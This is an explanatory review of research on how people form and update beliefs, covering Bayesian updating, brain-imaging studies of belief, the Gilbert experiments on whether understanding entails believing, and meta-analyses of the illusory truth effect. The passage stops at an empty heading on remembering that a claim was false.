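# How the human brain forms and keeps beliefs, and how far a trusted source can control them

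## What is a belief, and how can it be measured in a mind or a brain?

A person who believes a claim regards it as true and is disposed to reason and act on it. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at 23:40 plans the evening around that time. Most beliefs come from other people. Hardly anyone has personally checked the date of a battle, the safe dose of a drug or the population of Jakarta, so people have to judge sources as well as claims. Psychologists study that judgement with ratings, choices and memory tests, and neuroscientists add brain recordings. In some recent experiments, the source is a conversational AI system.

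### Belief, credence, confidence and attitude

Belief can come in degrees. A person's credence in a claim is how strongly they believe it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Confidence is how sure they are of their own judgement, whether they judged the claim true or false. Someone who answers "false" and is 90 per cent sure of that answer has high confidence but a credence of roughly 0.1.

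Philosophers use "attitude" for any relation between a thinker and a claim, such as believing, hoping or doubting. Social psychologists have traditionally preferred the word to "belief", according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In their work, an attitude often includes an evaluation. A person's attitude to a vaccine, for example, can combine the belief that it works with a feeling for or against it, so the attitude can change while the belief stays the same.

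The simplest way to measure a belief is to ask. Participants mark a statement as true or false, rate its truth on a scale, or give the probability that it is true. *The value of beliefs* (Bromberg-Martin and Sharot, 2020) points out that researchers cannot directly check whether the answers are genuine, and that the method works only with people who have language. Asking can also create the belief it is meant to measure. Most people have never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but if asked, they would immediately infer from their other beliefs that he was not.

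Researchers can instead infer belief from choices. If the left button pays out in one state of the world and the right button in another, the button a person presses indicates which state they think they are in. Bets can measure confidence, since participants earn most by betting a lot when sure and little when unsure, though a cautious person will bet low even when sure. More confident people also often answer faster and are more reluctant to change their answer when they see contrary evidence.

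A belief can also be tested by its effect on later behaviour. The Encyclopedia describes a design in which researchers give one group cigarettes with nicotine and another group cigarettes without it, and tell half of each group that theirs contain nicotine and the other half that theirs do not. This lets researchers separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the drug. Gu and colleagues (2015) found that believing one was getting nicotine had a larger effect on craving and reward learning than the nicotine itself.

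These measures can disagree. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot cite an experiment in which people's eyes accurately followed small changes in a target's motion, even though the same people described those changes wrongly. People may also answer "true" for reasons other than accuracy. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) gives the example of two people who believe that a Republican will win the next election, one after studying the polls and the other out of loyalty to a political group. Across three studies with 1,843 American adults, participants treated these as different kinds of believing, even when the claim and the believer's certainty were the same. This is evidence about how people describe other minds, and only indirect evidence that minds contain two kinds of belief. It is still a reason to prefer experiments in which participants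 both give a rating and have something to lose.

### How evidence changes a belief

Bayes' rule gives a standard for belief updating, the change in credence after new evidence or testimony. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, one chance that the claim is true against four that it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

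The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a driver gives odds of 1 to 4 that a bridge is closed. A friend then phones to say it is closed, and this call is eight times as probable if the bridge is closed as if it is open. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so the driver's credence rises from 0.2 to about 0.67.

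If a second friend has seen the bridge for herself and is equally reliable, her call multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 16 to 1. If she is only repeating what the first friend told her, her call is about equally probable whether or not the bridge is closed. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the odds should stay close to 2 to 1. The figure of 8 has to come from an estimate of the friend's reliability, because the rule does not supply it. The rule describes how beliefs should change, and psychologists disagree about how closely people follow it.

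Many models of the brain use a simpler rule. They start from prediction error, the difference between what was expected and what was observed, and correct the belief by a fraction of that error:

new belief = old belief + learning rate × prediction error

A commuter puts the chance of a late bus at 0.2. The bus is late, which counts as 1, so the error is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.28. If the next bus is on time, which counts as 0, the error is −0.28 and the estimate falls to about 0.25. A high learning rate lets a person keep up with a changing world but makes them overreact to chance events.

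The best-studied case in the brain is reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward predicted. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot describe dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain that respond when the monkey gets more or less water than predicted, and respond similarly when it gets more or less information than predicted. Human fMRI studies find comparable signals. The learning rule needs an outcome to compare with the prediction, but people never observe one for many of their beliefs, such as those about history or the causes of a disease.

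### A working definition of capture

The two rules help to define capture, the extreme case of trust in a source. A captured person's beliefs on a subject follow one source whatever the evidence, with no working check that would expose the source's errors. This definition is specific to this reference, and capture is not a recognised disorder. It has three parts: the person gives one source very heavy weight, loses independent checks on it, and gets feedback that further raises trust in it.

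Even very strong trust in a source is outweighed if independent evidence against what it reports keeps arriving. If the driver treats a navigation app as so reliable that its report of a closed bridge has a likelihood ratio of 100, odds of 1 to 4 that the bridge is closed become 25 to 1. One independent witness who says the bridge is open, with a ratio of 8 in the other direction, lowers the odds to about 3 to 1, and the driver still believes the app. A second such witness lowers them to about 2 to 5, and the driver changes their mind. The driver stops getting independent evidence if they no longer ask anyone else, or ask only people who got their information from the app.

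The feedback part concerns how trust changes. A person can learn how reliable a source is by comparing its claims with what turns out to be true. If the person's idea of what is true comes from the same source, the two will nearly always match, and trust will grow without the source having earned it. A patient who relies on one doctor but would notice if the treatment failed is not captured, because the patient can still check the doctor's claims against the result. To test for capture, an experimenter would have to let the source be wrong and see whether the person comes to believe the error, and whether anything the person does would reveal it.

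### What brain recordings can and cannot show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. It can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but its timing is poor because these changes lag behind the activity of neurons by some seconds. Researchers usually subtract the signal in one condition from the signal in another and report where a difference remains. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, with timing in milliseconds but only a rough idea of where in the brain they arise. Both methods show which activity accompanies a task. Lesion studies test whether the task needs a given region by comparing people who have damage there with people who do not. However, such patients are few, and their injuries are seldom confined to one region.

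Seven regions come up repeatedly in research on belief:

- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is active when people judge value or think about themselves.
- The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex lies higher on the same surface and is active in uncertainty and in thinking about other people's minds.
- The striatum, deep in the brain, receives dopamine signals and takes part in learning from reward; the caudate is one of its parts.
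- The hippocampus, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, helps to form and retrieve memories.
- The perirhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, contributes to the sense that something is familiar.
- The amygdala, just in front of the hippocampus, responds to threat and also to novelty and other things that matter to the person.
- The insula, folded beneath the side of the brain, is active in taste, pain, disgust and awareness of the body.

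Harris, Sheth and Cohen describe their *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty* (2007, in print January 2008) as the first fMRI study of belief in general. Fourteen adults, seven men and seven women, read short statements in the scanner and pressed a button for true, false or undecidable. Each person had three seven-minute scans of about 100 statements. The statements came from seven categories (mathematical, geographical, autobiographical, religious, ethical, semantic and factual), so that any common pattern would reflect believing and not the subject matter. One mathematical item, reprinted in Scientific American's *Adam's Maxim and Spinoza's Conjecture*, was "62 can be evenly divided by 9." Afterwards the participants reviewed their answers, and the researchers dropped any that did not reflect what the person really believed.

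People took an average of 3.26 seconds to judge a statement true, 3.70 to judge it false and 3.66 to judge it undecidable. Only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex showed a higher signal for belief than for disbelief. Several areas, including the anterior insula on both sides, showed a higher signal for disbelief than for belief. Uncertainty was associated with more signal in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region linked to error and conflict, and less in the caudate. Because the insula is active in taste and disgust, Harris and colleagues suggested that "false propositions might actually disgust us".

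That suggestion is a reverse inference: it reasons from activity in a brain region back to the mental process behind it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' rule to estimate how strong the evidence for such an inference is. His example was Broca's area, a frontal region known for its role in language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, a region of interest there was active in 19 per cent of those that involved language and 8 per cent of those that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Seeing the activity should therefore raise a credence of 0.5 that a task involved language to 0.69, and a credence of 0.2 to only about 0.36. Activity in the insula may also be weak evidence of disgust. Modinos, Ormel and Aleman (2009), in *Activation of Anterior Insula during Self-Reflection*, found the region active when people thought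 about their own qualities, which need not involve disgust.

In *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, Harris, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) scanned 15 committed Christians and 15 nonbelievers. They replicated the ventromedial result for both religious and ordinary statements, but not the insula result. It is less clear what the ventromedial result means. In both studies, the signal there fell below baseline for true and false statements, and fell further for false ones. This region often becomes less active during demanding tasks, and participants took longer to reject a statement than to accept it, so some of the difference may reflect effort. The 2007 paper argues against this explanation, noting that disbelief and uncertainty took equally long and still produced different patterns. But that does not rule out effort in the comparison between belief and disbelief,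 where the response times did differ.

Another complication is that participants in the original study were never asked how sure they were of their "true" and "false" answers, as Bruns, Scholz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief*. The same laboratory had already collected separate ratings of belief and certainty in Gerchen, Glock and colleagues (2024), *The truth is in there*. Bruns and colleagues did so again with 27 participants, who judged statements about themselves, a close friend or relative, and Angela Merkel. Both experiments linked the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to belief and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex to uncertainty. The belief effect was stronger during the decision in the earlier study, but appeared only while participants were reading in the later one.

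Bruns and colleagues say their analysis was probably underpowered, meaning it had too small a chance of detecting real effects. With 14 participants, an ordinary within-person comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. With 27 participants, the effect must still be about 0.56 standard deviations. Whole-brain analyses use stricter thresholds, so they need even larger effects. Small studies therefore miss many real effects, and a region's absence from their results is only weak evidence that it isn't involved. They also tend to overestimate the effects they do detect, because an effect is more likely to pass the threshold when chance has inflated its estimate.

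Reading one person's belief from a scan is harder still. *Reliability of a functional magnetic resonance imaging task of emotional conflict* reports activity in the expected regions across its participants as a group, but for the more complex comparisons the median reliability in those regions was 0.1 or less, where 1 means perfectly consistent measurement. So although the ventromedial finding has recurred in several small samples, it describes group averages and can't be used to detect what one person believes. It also leaves open whether the region helps to produce belief or responds after a person has accepted a claim.

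### A provisional model of belief formation

Brain imaging can only test ideas about belief that someone has first spelled out. Connors and Halligan (2022), in *Revealing the Cognitive Neuroscience of Belief*, propose five stages. First, something triggers the process, such as an odd perception, a memory or a remark from a trusted person. The mind then draws on what it already believes to work out what the trigger means. Next, it evaluates the candidate explanation by how well it accounts for the trigger and fits existing beliefs. An explanation that passes becomes a belief and joins related ones. It then influences what the person notices, perceives and remembers.

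Much of the support for the model comes from delusions. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone they know. Several such patients lack the normal bodily response to familiar faces, which could make a spouse seem like a stranger. But some people have anomalous experiences without becoming deluded, which suggests that a separate evaluation stage exists and can fail. Connors and Halligan call their account "preliminary and underspecified", and it does not yet link each stage to particular brain processes. The order of the stages is also disputed, because the model puts evaluation before belief, while on a rival view understanding a claim already means accepting it.

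## Does understanding a claim mean believing it at first?

The dispute over whether evaluation comes before belief goes back to Descartes and Spinoza. On the Cartesian model, a listener first understands a claim without judging whether it is true, and then accepts or rejects it. On the Spinozan model, understanding a claim includes believing it, at least for a moment, and rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes effort.

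*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the two kinds of mind to libraries. One librarian puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so a book with no tag is obviously unread. Another librarian tags only the fiction, which saves a lot of work, but a new novel will pass for nonfiction until somebody reads it. Like the second librarian, a Spinozan mind tags only the claims it has found to be false, so it treats a new claim as true.

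Distracting people while they judge a claim might show whether understanding it means believing it at first. If acceptance and rejection are two outcomes of one process, a distraction should impair both about equally. If people accept a claim as they understand it and rejection is an extra step, a distraction should leave them believing false claims without impairing their judgement of true ones. Ordinary questioning can't distinguish these possibilities, because people with enough time would reach the same conclusion either way.

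### Gilbert's experiments

In the first experiment, 35 women at the University of Texas thought they were learning Hopi vocabulary. They read 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The supposed Hopi words were nonsense, so the women had no prior knowledge of them. Each sentence stayed on the screen for eight seconds. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after this verdict, and the participant had to press a button as fast as possible. In the test that followed, participants marked each sentence as true, false, shown without a verdict, or never shown.

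In a second experiment, 20 women, 18 of whom remained in the analysis, watched videos of smiling men. They learned whether each man's happiness was true or false either just before or just after seeing his face. The interruption was also harder, because participants had to decide whether a tone was high or low. The table gives the percentage of items that participants later identified correctly.

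| Experiment | True, no interruption | True, interrupted | False, no interruption | False, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopi words | 55 | 58 | 55 | 35 |
| Smiling faces | 60 | 65 | 65 | 35 |

Interruption reduced accuracy only on the false items, as the Spinozan model predicts. When the Hopi test included sentences that participants had never seen, they called 8 per cent of them false and only 3 per cent true, so they were not simply answering "true" whenever their memory failed.

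The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, though. Each person saw only two interrupted false sentences in the Hopi experiment, so the figure of 35 per cent comes from about 70 answers. Correct answers fell by 20 percentage points, but "true" answers rose by only 12, from 21 to 33 per cent, and that rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Other responses accounted for the remaining 8 points, and a person who had suspended judgement might also have answered "no information".

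The face experiment tested whether people can prepare themselves to disbelieve. Participants did no better when they learned that a smile was false before seeing it than when they learned afterwards, and Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that initial acceptance is hard to control. But each person was interrupted on only one false smile identified beforehand and one identified afterwards. This gave eighteen answers of each kind, too few to rule out a benefit from the advance warning.

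In the third experiment, 30 students memorised facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. They then judged some statements as true or false, and speed-read others before judging them about ten seconds later. Speed-reading a statement beforehand raised accuracy from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent for true statements, but lowered it from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent for false ones. Familiarity could explain this too, because people judge repeated statements truer than new ones. Gilbert and colleagues answer that participants who had already *judged* a false statement became more accurate the next time, so exposure alone did not reduce accuracy. But those participants could also remember their earlier verdict, whereas the speed-readers had not made one.

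In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone studied consequential decisions rather than vocabulary. Participants acted as judges in two robbery cases and read a mixture of true statements, printed in black, and false statements, printed in red. Marsh and Yang (2017) compare this mixture to what a real judge might hear. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. Half of the participants also had to watch a stream of digits below the text and press a button whenever a 5 appeared.

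Undistracted participants proposed an average of 7.03 years in prison when the false statements aggravated the crime and 6.03 years when they excused it, according to a summary on the essay site Read the Sequences. For distracted participants, the figures were 11.15 and 5.83 years. The false statements changed the average sentence by one year without distraction and by more than five years with it, even though everyone knew what the red type meant. Distracted participants also remembered more of the false statements as true. In another of the experiments, people read false information about a college student and then judged how likeable the student was. Time pressure had a similar effect to distraction.

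The sentencing result is striking, but *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) points out that people searched for digits only while reading false statements. Memory for the true statements might have suffered just as much if people had been distracted while reading those too.

### When people can reject a claim at once

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor is almost useless, because a twyrin could still be anything else. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected in *Believe It or Not* that this was why Gilbert's participants had trouble. When knowing that a sentence is false tells people so little, they can only store the sentence with a "false" tag, which an interruption can dislodge. Learning that someone does *not* own a television is more informative. It suggests that the person is unusual, and people can remember that impression instead.

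Twenty Princeton students saw photographs of people, each with a statement labelled true or false, and tones interrupted some of the trials. Other students had already rated the 48 statements for how much each would reveal about a person if true and if false. When learning that a statement was false revealed little, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast", the results matched Gilbert's pattern. When it was informative, interruption did not affect how well participants remembered that the statement was false. The sample was small, but each participant contributed six answers to each of these comparisons, against two in the Hopi experiment. The difference between the two kinds of statement was statistically significant (p = 0.005).

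In their second experiment, 16 students had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. People do this faster when something they have just read brings the word to mind. After "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", the word might be "optimist". Participants took 626 milliseconds to recognise such words when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false, and 698 when they did not yet know. Response times for the unlabelled statements were therefore closer to those for false statements, although they should have matched those for true ones if people accept whatever they understand. The test is indirect, since a word can come to mind without belief, and a "true" label might strengthen a belief that was already there. The result still counts against the idea that people treat an unlabelled claim just like one they know to be true.

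Existing knowledge also helps people reject claims. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann note that most of the evidence for Gilbert's model comes from experiments with invented facts, which people can't check against what they know. In experiments with statements that people could check, they had more trouble giving a positive response in an unrelated task after reading a false statement, which suggests that they had begun to reject it without being asked to. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation*, a review of such research, concludes that the mind can successfully reject information spontaneously.

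*Plausibility matters* (Vorms and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered replication of the Hopi experiment, tested the role of knowledge by varying how plausible the claims were. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible claims. People seemed to encode those as false from the start, which they could not do if they always accepted a claim before assessing it.

In *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, Street and Richardson (2015) found that participants who could say they were unsure showed less bias towards "true" than those who had to choose between true and false. A forced choice can make a mild leaning look like full belief. Suppose four out of five statements that a person hears are true. A credence of 0.8 is then a sensible starting point for a new claim with nothing against it, but if the only buttons are "true" and "false", the person will press "true" every time. Gilbert's Hopi test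 had a "no information" button, but it was for sentences that had appeared without a verdict, not for verdicts that the participant was unsure of.

### A bias that needs no distraction

Pantazi and colleagues found a different problem with Gilbert's account when they adapted the robbery cases for French-speaking students in Brussels. In their first experiment, 74 people listened to crime reports in which one speaker always told the truth and the other always gave false information. Half also had to count every form of the verb *avoir*, during both true and false statements. The falsehoods affected how severely people judged the criminals, but about equally in both groups (the effect size was 0.48 with distraction and 0.57 without it). Distraction made memory worse in general, but it did not make people especially likely to misremember false statements as true.

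A second experiment, with 43 participants, returned to coloured text and a digit search and again found that distraction did not increase the effect of the falsehoods. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because participants responded correctly on only 18 per cent of the distraction trials and may not have been paying much attention to the task. Listeners in the first experiment detected about 70 per cent of the verb forms.

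The bias persisted in a third experiment with equal numbers of true and false statements, so participants were not just learning that most statements were true. In a fourth, the statements appeared one at a time in a list instead of in a story, and participants showed no overall tendency to mistake false statements for true ones. A story may make it harder to remember which label each claim had.

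These results count against the Spinozan explanation, but the false statements still influenced undistracted listeners who knew which speaker was unreliable. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that this happens after comprehension, when people remember what they heard but forget that it was false. If so, a person could reject a claim on hearing it and come to believe it later.

### The Spinozan defence and truth-default theory

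Eric Mandelbaum defended the strong Spinozan view in *Thinking Is Believing* (2014) and, with Nicolas Porot, in *The Science of Belief* (2021). On this view, people accept ideas automatically and passively, but rejecting them takes a separate, effortful process. Besides the interruption experiments, the defence draws on findings such as these: people tend to look for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis even when they have no reason to favour it, and they keep some of their impressions after learning that an experimenter made up the evidence. Both findings make sense if merely considering an idea involves believing it.

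Mandelbaum also allows for beliefs that a person is unaware of and that contradict one another. Someone might sincerely call a claim false while the initial belief in it remains in memory. This would explain why rejected claims can continue to influence people, but it also makes the theory difficult to test. If people can correctly answer "false" and still hold a hidden belief in the claim, experiments like Hasson's can hardly count against the theory. The findings about hypotheses and made-up evidence have other explanations, including that people forget the labels.

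Timothy Levine makes a weaker claim in his truth-default theory (2014). He proposes that people normally presume that others are honest, without thinking about it, and become suspicious when something prompts them to. The prompt could be an obvious motive to lie, a story that doesn't make sense, a conflict with what they already know, or a warning from someone else. Levine argues that the presumption serves people well because most communication is honest.

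Research on lie detection fits this account. In their 2006 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly classified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, so they leaned towards believing what they heard. Unlike the strong Spinozan view, truth-default theory is consistent with people rejecting an implausible claim immediately.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

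If rejection is a separate process, brain damage might impair it and leave comprehension intact. Erik Asp and colleagues propose a version of this idea called false tagging theory, in which people initially believe what they understand, and the prefrontal cortex then attaches a "false" tag to the ideas they come to doubt. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex should therefore make people more credulous.

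*A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt* (2012) tested this by showing eight consumer advertisements to 18 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 21 patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex and 10 healthy people. The patients with ventromedial damage believed the misleading advertisements more than either of the other groups did and were the most inclined to buy the products, even when a disclaimer corrected the misleading impression.

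Another study by the same laboratory, *Authoritarianism, Religious Fundamentalism, and the Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2012), compared 10 patients with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 who had had a serious medical event that did not involve the brain. The ventromedial patients scored higher on both authoritarianism and religious fundamentalism. Asp and colleagues see this as another failure of doubt, but it does not replicate the advertising result, because questionnaires about authority and religion measure something different from belief in a product claim. The patients may also have held those views before their injury.

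The advertising study is better evidence that the region contributes to doubt than that belief comes first. It measured what patients concluded, not whether they believed the claims before evaluating them, so a Cartesian mind with a damaged evaluation process could produce the same result. The patients may also have had trouble weighing up a purchase, since the region is involved in judging value. And the theory fits poorly with the brain scans by Harris and colleagues, in which the ventromedial signal was higher when people believed a statement than when they rejected it. If the region tagged falsehoods, we would more naturally expect a higher signal for rejected statements.

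### Are people gullible?

Gilbert and colleagues ended their 1990 paper by calling human beings "more gullible than they are suspicious", and Mercier (2017) cites this as an example of how widespread that view has become. But when people judge news, they tend to err towards doubt. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 articles in which 194,438 participants rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12), but they were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (d = 0.32).

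These participants knew they were judging accuracy, which should suspend a truth default. Someone scrolling past the same headlines may be less critical. The ratings also record only a final judgement, so a strict Spinozan could say that people believed each headline briefly before rejecting it. That belief would matter little in practice if people usually corrected it within seconds. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against general gullibility, at least when people are paying attention to whether a claim is true.

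The evidence that understanding always brings belief is therefore weak. The best of it comes from small experiments with invented facts, and the effect weakens or disappears when a claim is implausible, when knowing that it is false is informative, or when people can say they are unsure. There is better evidence for the more limited claim that people tend to accept a plausible statement when they know nothing against it and have no reason to distrust the speaker. They can withhold acceptance, but a false statement may still influence them later, even if they knew it was false when they heard it.

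## Why does repetition make a claim seem truer?

People tend to judge repeated statements truer than new ones, even when the repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it occurs with both true and false statements.

### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the effect in 1977. Their participants rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, weeks apart. Some statements were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some were false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). In the second and third sessions, participants saw some of the earlier statements again, mixed with new ones. Ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, as much for false statements as for true ones (Hassan and Barber, 2021, *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*).

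In most later experiments, participants first read a set of statements, often while rating how interesting each one is. After a delay, they judge the truth of those statements and of new ones. The effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements. Researchers usually rotate the statements so that each is new to some participants and repeated for others. Otherwise, the repeated set might seem truer just because its statements were already more believable.

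This design removes the usual reasons for believing a claim more on a second hearing. Nobody has confirmed the statement in the meantime, and the experimenter repeats false statements as readily as true ones. The second showing should not change how strongly a person believes the statement, just as the call from the friend who only repeats what another friend said about the bridge should not.

### How large is the effect?

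*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for bias, the average effect was g = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), or just over a third of a standard deviation.

The correction was necessary because small studies reported larger effects than large ones. This happens when small studies that find no effect go unpublished, although small studies can also differ from large ones in other ways. An earlier review had found that a suspiciously high 96 per cent of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results. Ye and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate the effect that a study with no sampling error would find. This method is less accurate when results vary a lot between studies, as they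 do here. Many articles also left out statistics needed for the calculation, and the average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how the reviewers filled the gaps.

Only 43 of the 182 studies were at low risk of bias. The other 139 raised some concerns, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. But the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. Nearly all the research came from Europe and North America.

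The effect is therefore well established, but its size varies a lot. The review's variance estimates imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. In some conditions, repetition probably does nothing or even makes a claim seem less true.

### What strengthens or weakens it

The table shows how the effect varied with experimental design. The middle column gives unadjusted averages for groups of studies that may also differ in other ways. The last column gives differences adjusted for the other features the reviewers recorded, so the two columns don't match exactly.

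| Feature | Average effect (g, unadjusted) | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Task at first exposure | Judging truth 0.10; unrelated task 0.42; passive reading or listening 0.47 | Judging truth: 0.32 lower than an unrelated task, 0.46 lower than passive exposure |
| Material | Headlines 0.17; plain statements 0.41 | Headlines: 0.25 lower |
| Cue at first exposure | "False" cue −0.18; no cue 0.43; "true" cue 0.70 | "False" cue: 0.66 lower than no cue |
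| General warning before exposure | Warning 0.34; no warning 0.44 | Not significant |
| General warning before the test | Warning 0.38; no warning 0.37 | Not significant |

The cues that a statement was false included labels, doubtful wording such as "it is unlikely that", speakers participants knew to be unreliable, and feedback after reading. The negative average means people judged repeated statements *less* true than new ones if they had learned the repeated ones were false. But this reversal appears only in the unadjusted averages, so it describes the studies researchers happened to run. Labels seemed to work less well than the other cues, although this comparison rests on only five effect sizes for labels.

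The review found no reliable benefit from general warnings, which tell people that some statements are false without identifying them. Its evidence on this is limited, because many articles did not report what participants had been told, and only 41 effect sizes clearly came from people who had received no warning before exposure. In an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues, which the review cites, a warning before exposure did reduce the effect.

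The smaller effect for headlines may mean that people read news more critically than trivia. It may also arise because trivia experiments use statements whose truth is hard to guess, while headline experiments often do not.

### Fluency, linked memories and useful evidence

Most researchers explain the effect by processing fluency, the ease with which a statement is read, understood or brought to mind. A repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. If that is right, anything else that makes a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer. Studies have found this with readable fonts and easily understood speech, but Schmidt and Heck (2026) note in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* that such manipulations have had mixed results, while repetition works consistently. *Illusory implications* contrasts the fluency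 account with Gilbert's acceptance model, which suggests that people may simply believe what they read, even in an experiment.

In Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom's referential theory, repetition makes a statement seem truer by strengthening links between ideas in memory. A statement about how long giraffes are pregnant activates what a person already knows about giraffes and pregnancy. Reading it connects these memories more strongly, so its parts fit together better when the person sees the statement again. The links also have to be consistent in meaning, so a second statement that uses the same words to say something incompatible should not seem truer. The theory correctly predicts that a paraphrase will increase belief as much as an exact repetition. But fluency theory can explain this too, because a familiar idea is easier to understand even in new words. The two theories are compatible,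 since stronger links between memories could make a repeated statement easier to process.

On a third account, treating repetition as evidence is usually reasonable. If three people report a claim independently, and each is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false, their reports raise even odds to 8 to 1. Few people can remember everyone who told them something, so a sense of having heard it before could serve as a rough summary of those reports. The habit misleads people in laboratory experiments, where the repetition carries no information about whether the claim is true.

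This account can be combined with fluency, since people may have learned from experience that claims that are easy to process are more often true. In support of this, experimenters have reversed the effect by leading participants to associate fluency with falsehood.

Schmidt and Heck told participants how many of the statements were true. In two of their experiments, with 208 and 240 people, participants earned money for correct answers. Repeating an unfamiliar statement raised the proportion of "true" answers by 4 or 5 percentage points when most statements were false, and by 11 or 12 points when most were true. Relying less on repetition makes sense when falsehoods are common. But their first experiment, with 170 people and no payment for accuracy, found no clear difference between these conditions. Ye and colleagues also found no relation between the size of the repetition effect and the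 proportion of true statements, although participants in many studies would not have known that proportion. People may adjust how much they rely on repetition only when they know how reliable the material is and have a reason to be accurate.

### Does knowledge protect people?

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), by Fazio and colleagues, reports that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew the relevant facts. Psychologists call this failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect". Early researchers had assumed that repetition would sway people only when they did not know the answer. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes one of the experiments by Fazio and colleagues, in which 39 people judged 176 statements, half about things that people were likely to know, such as which ocean is the largest, and half about obscure facts,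 such as Billy the Kid's surname.

The 2015 study tested people's knowledge at the end, when the repeated statements might already have changed their answers. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, tested it beforehand and again found that repetition made claims seem truer even when people had known they were false.

Since then, researchers have disagreed about how knowledge and fluency combine. On a knowledge-first model, people search their memory for the answer and rely on fluency only if the search fails. On a fluency-first model, a sense of ease can make them answer "true" before they use their knowledge. The models make different predictions about repeated falsehoods that people know to be false. Suppose someone retrieves the relevant fact 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise guesses "true" 40 per cent of the time. Both models predict that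 the person will call a new falsehood true 8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.4).

Now suppose that repetition creates a 25 per cent chance of relying on fluency. If knowledge comes first, fluency matters only in the 20 per cent of cases where retrieval fails:

0.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.11

If fluency comes first, it can override knowledge in any case:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.31

The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better than the knowledge-first model did. However, the knowledge-first model in that comparison relied on the doubtful assumption that people recognise a familiar falsehood as easily as a familiar truth. The sentence "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" brings the right fact about gliders to mind less easily than the correct sentence does, and the reader must then notice the mismatch. When Schmidt and Heck dropped the assumption and reanalysed the data,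 the knowledge-first model fitted well.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) made a similar change and compared the models on seven existing data sets, but no model was clearly better. Its two new experiments, with 324 people in total, were designed to tell the models apart. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd falsehoods. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements (d = 0.37), followed by plausible falsehoods (d = 0.25) and absurd ones (d = 0.17). The knowledge-first model fitted these results, and the fluency-first model did not.

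In the second experiment, 126 students read either a helpful fact or an irrelevant one before each judgement. The helpful facts made them much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again did better than the rival model, but its predictions still differed significantly from the data (p = 0.001).

Schmidt and Heck's three experiments were also inconclusive. Analyses that pooled everyone's answers favoured the fluency-first model in all three, but analyses that allowed for differences between individuals favoured the knowledge-first model in two. The effect of repetition itself is easier to establish. In the first experiment, repeating falsehoods that most people could recognise raised the share of "true" answers from about 15 to 25 per cent in one group and from 19 to 29 per cent in the other. Knowledge limits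 the effect, especially for absurd claims, but does not reliably eliminate it.

### Remembering that a claim was false

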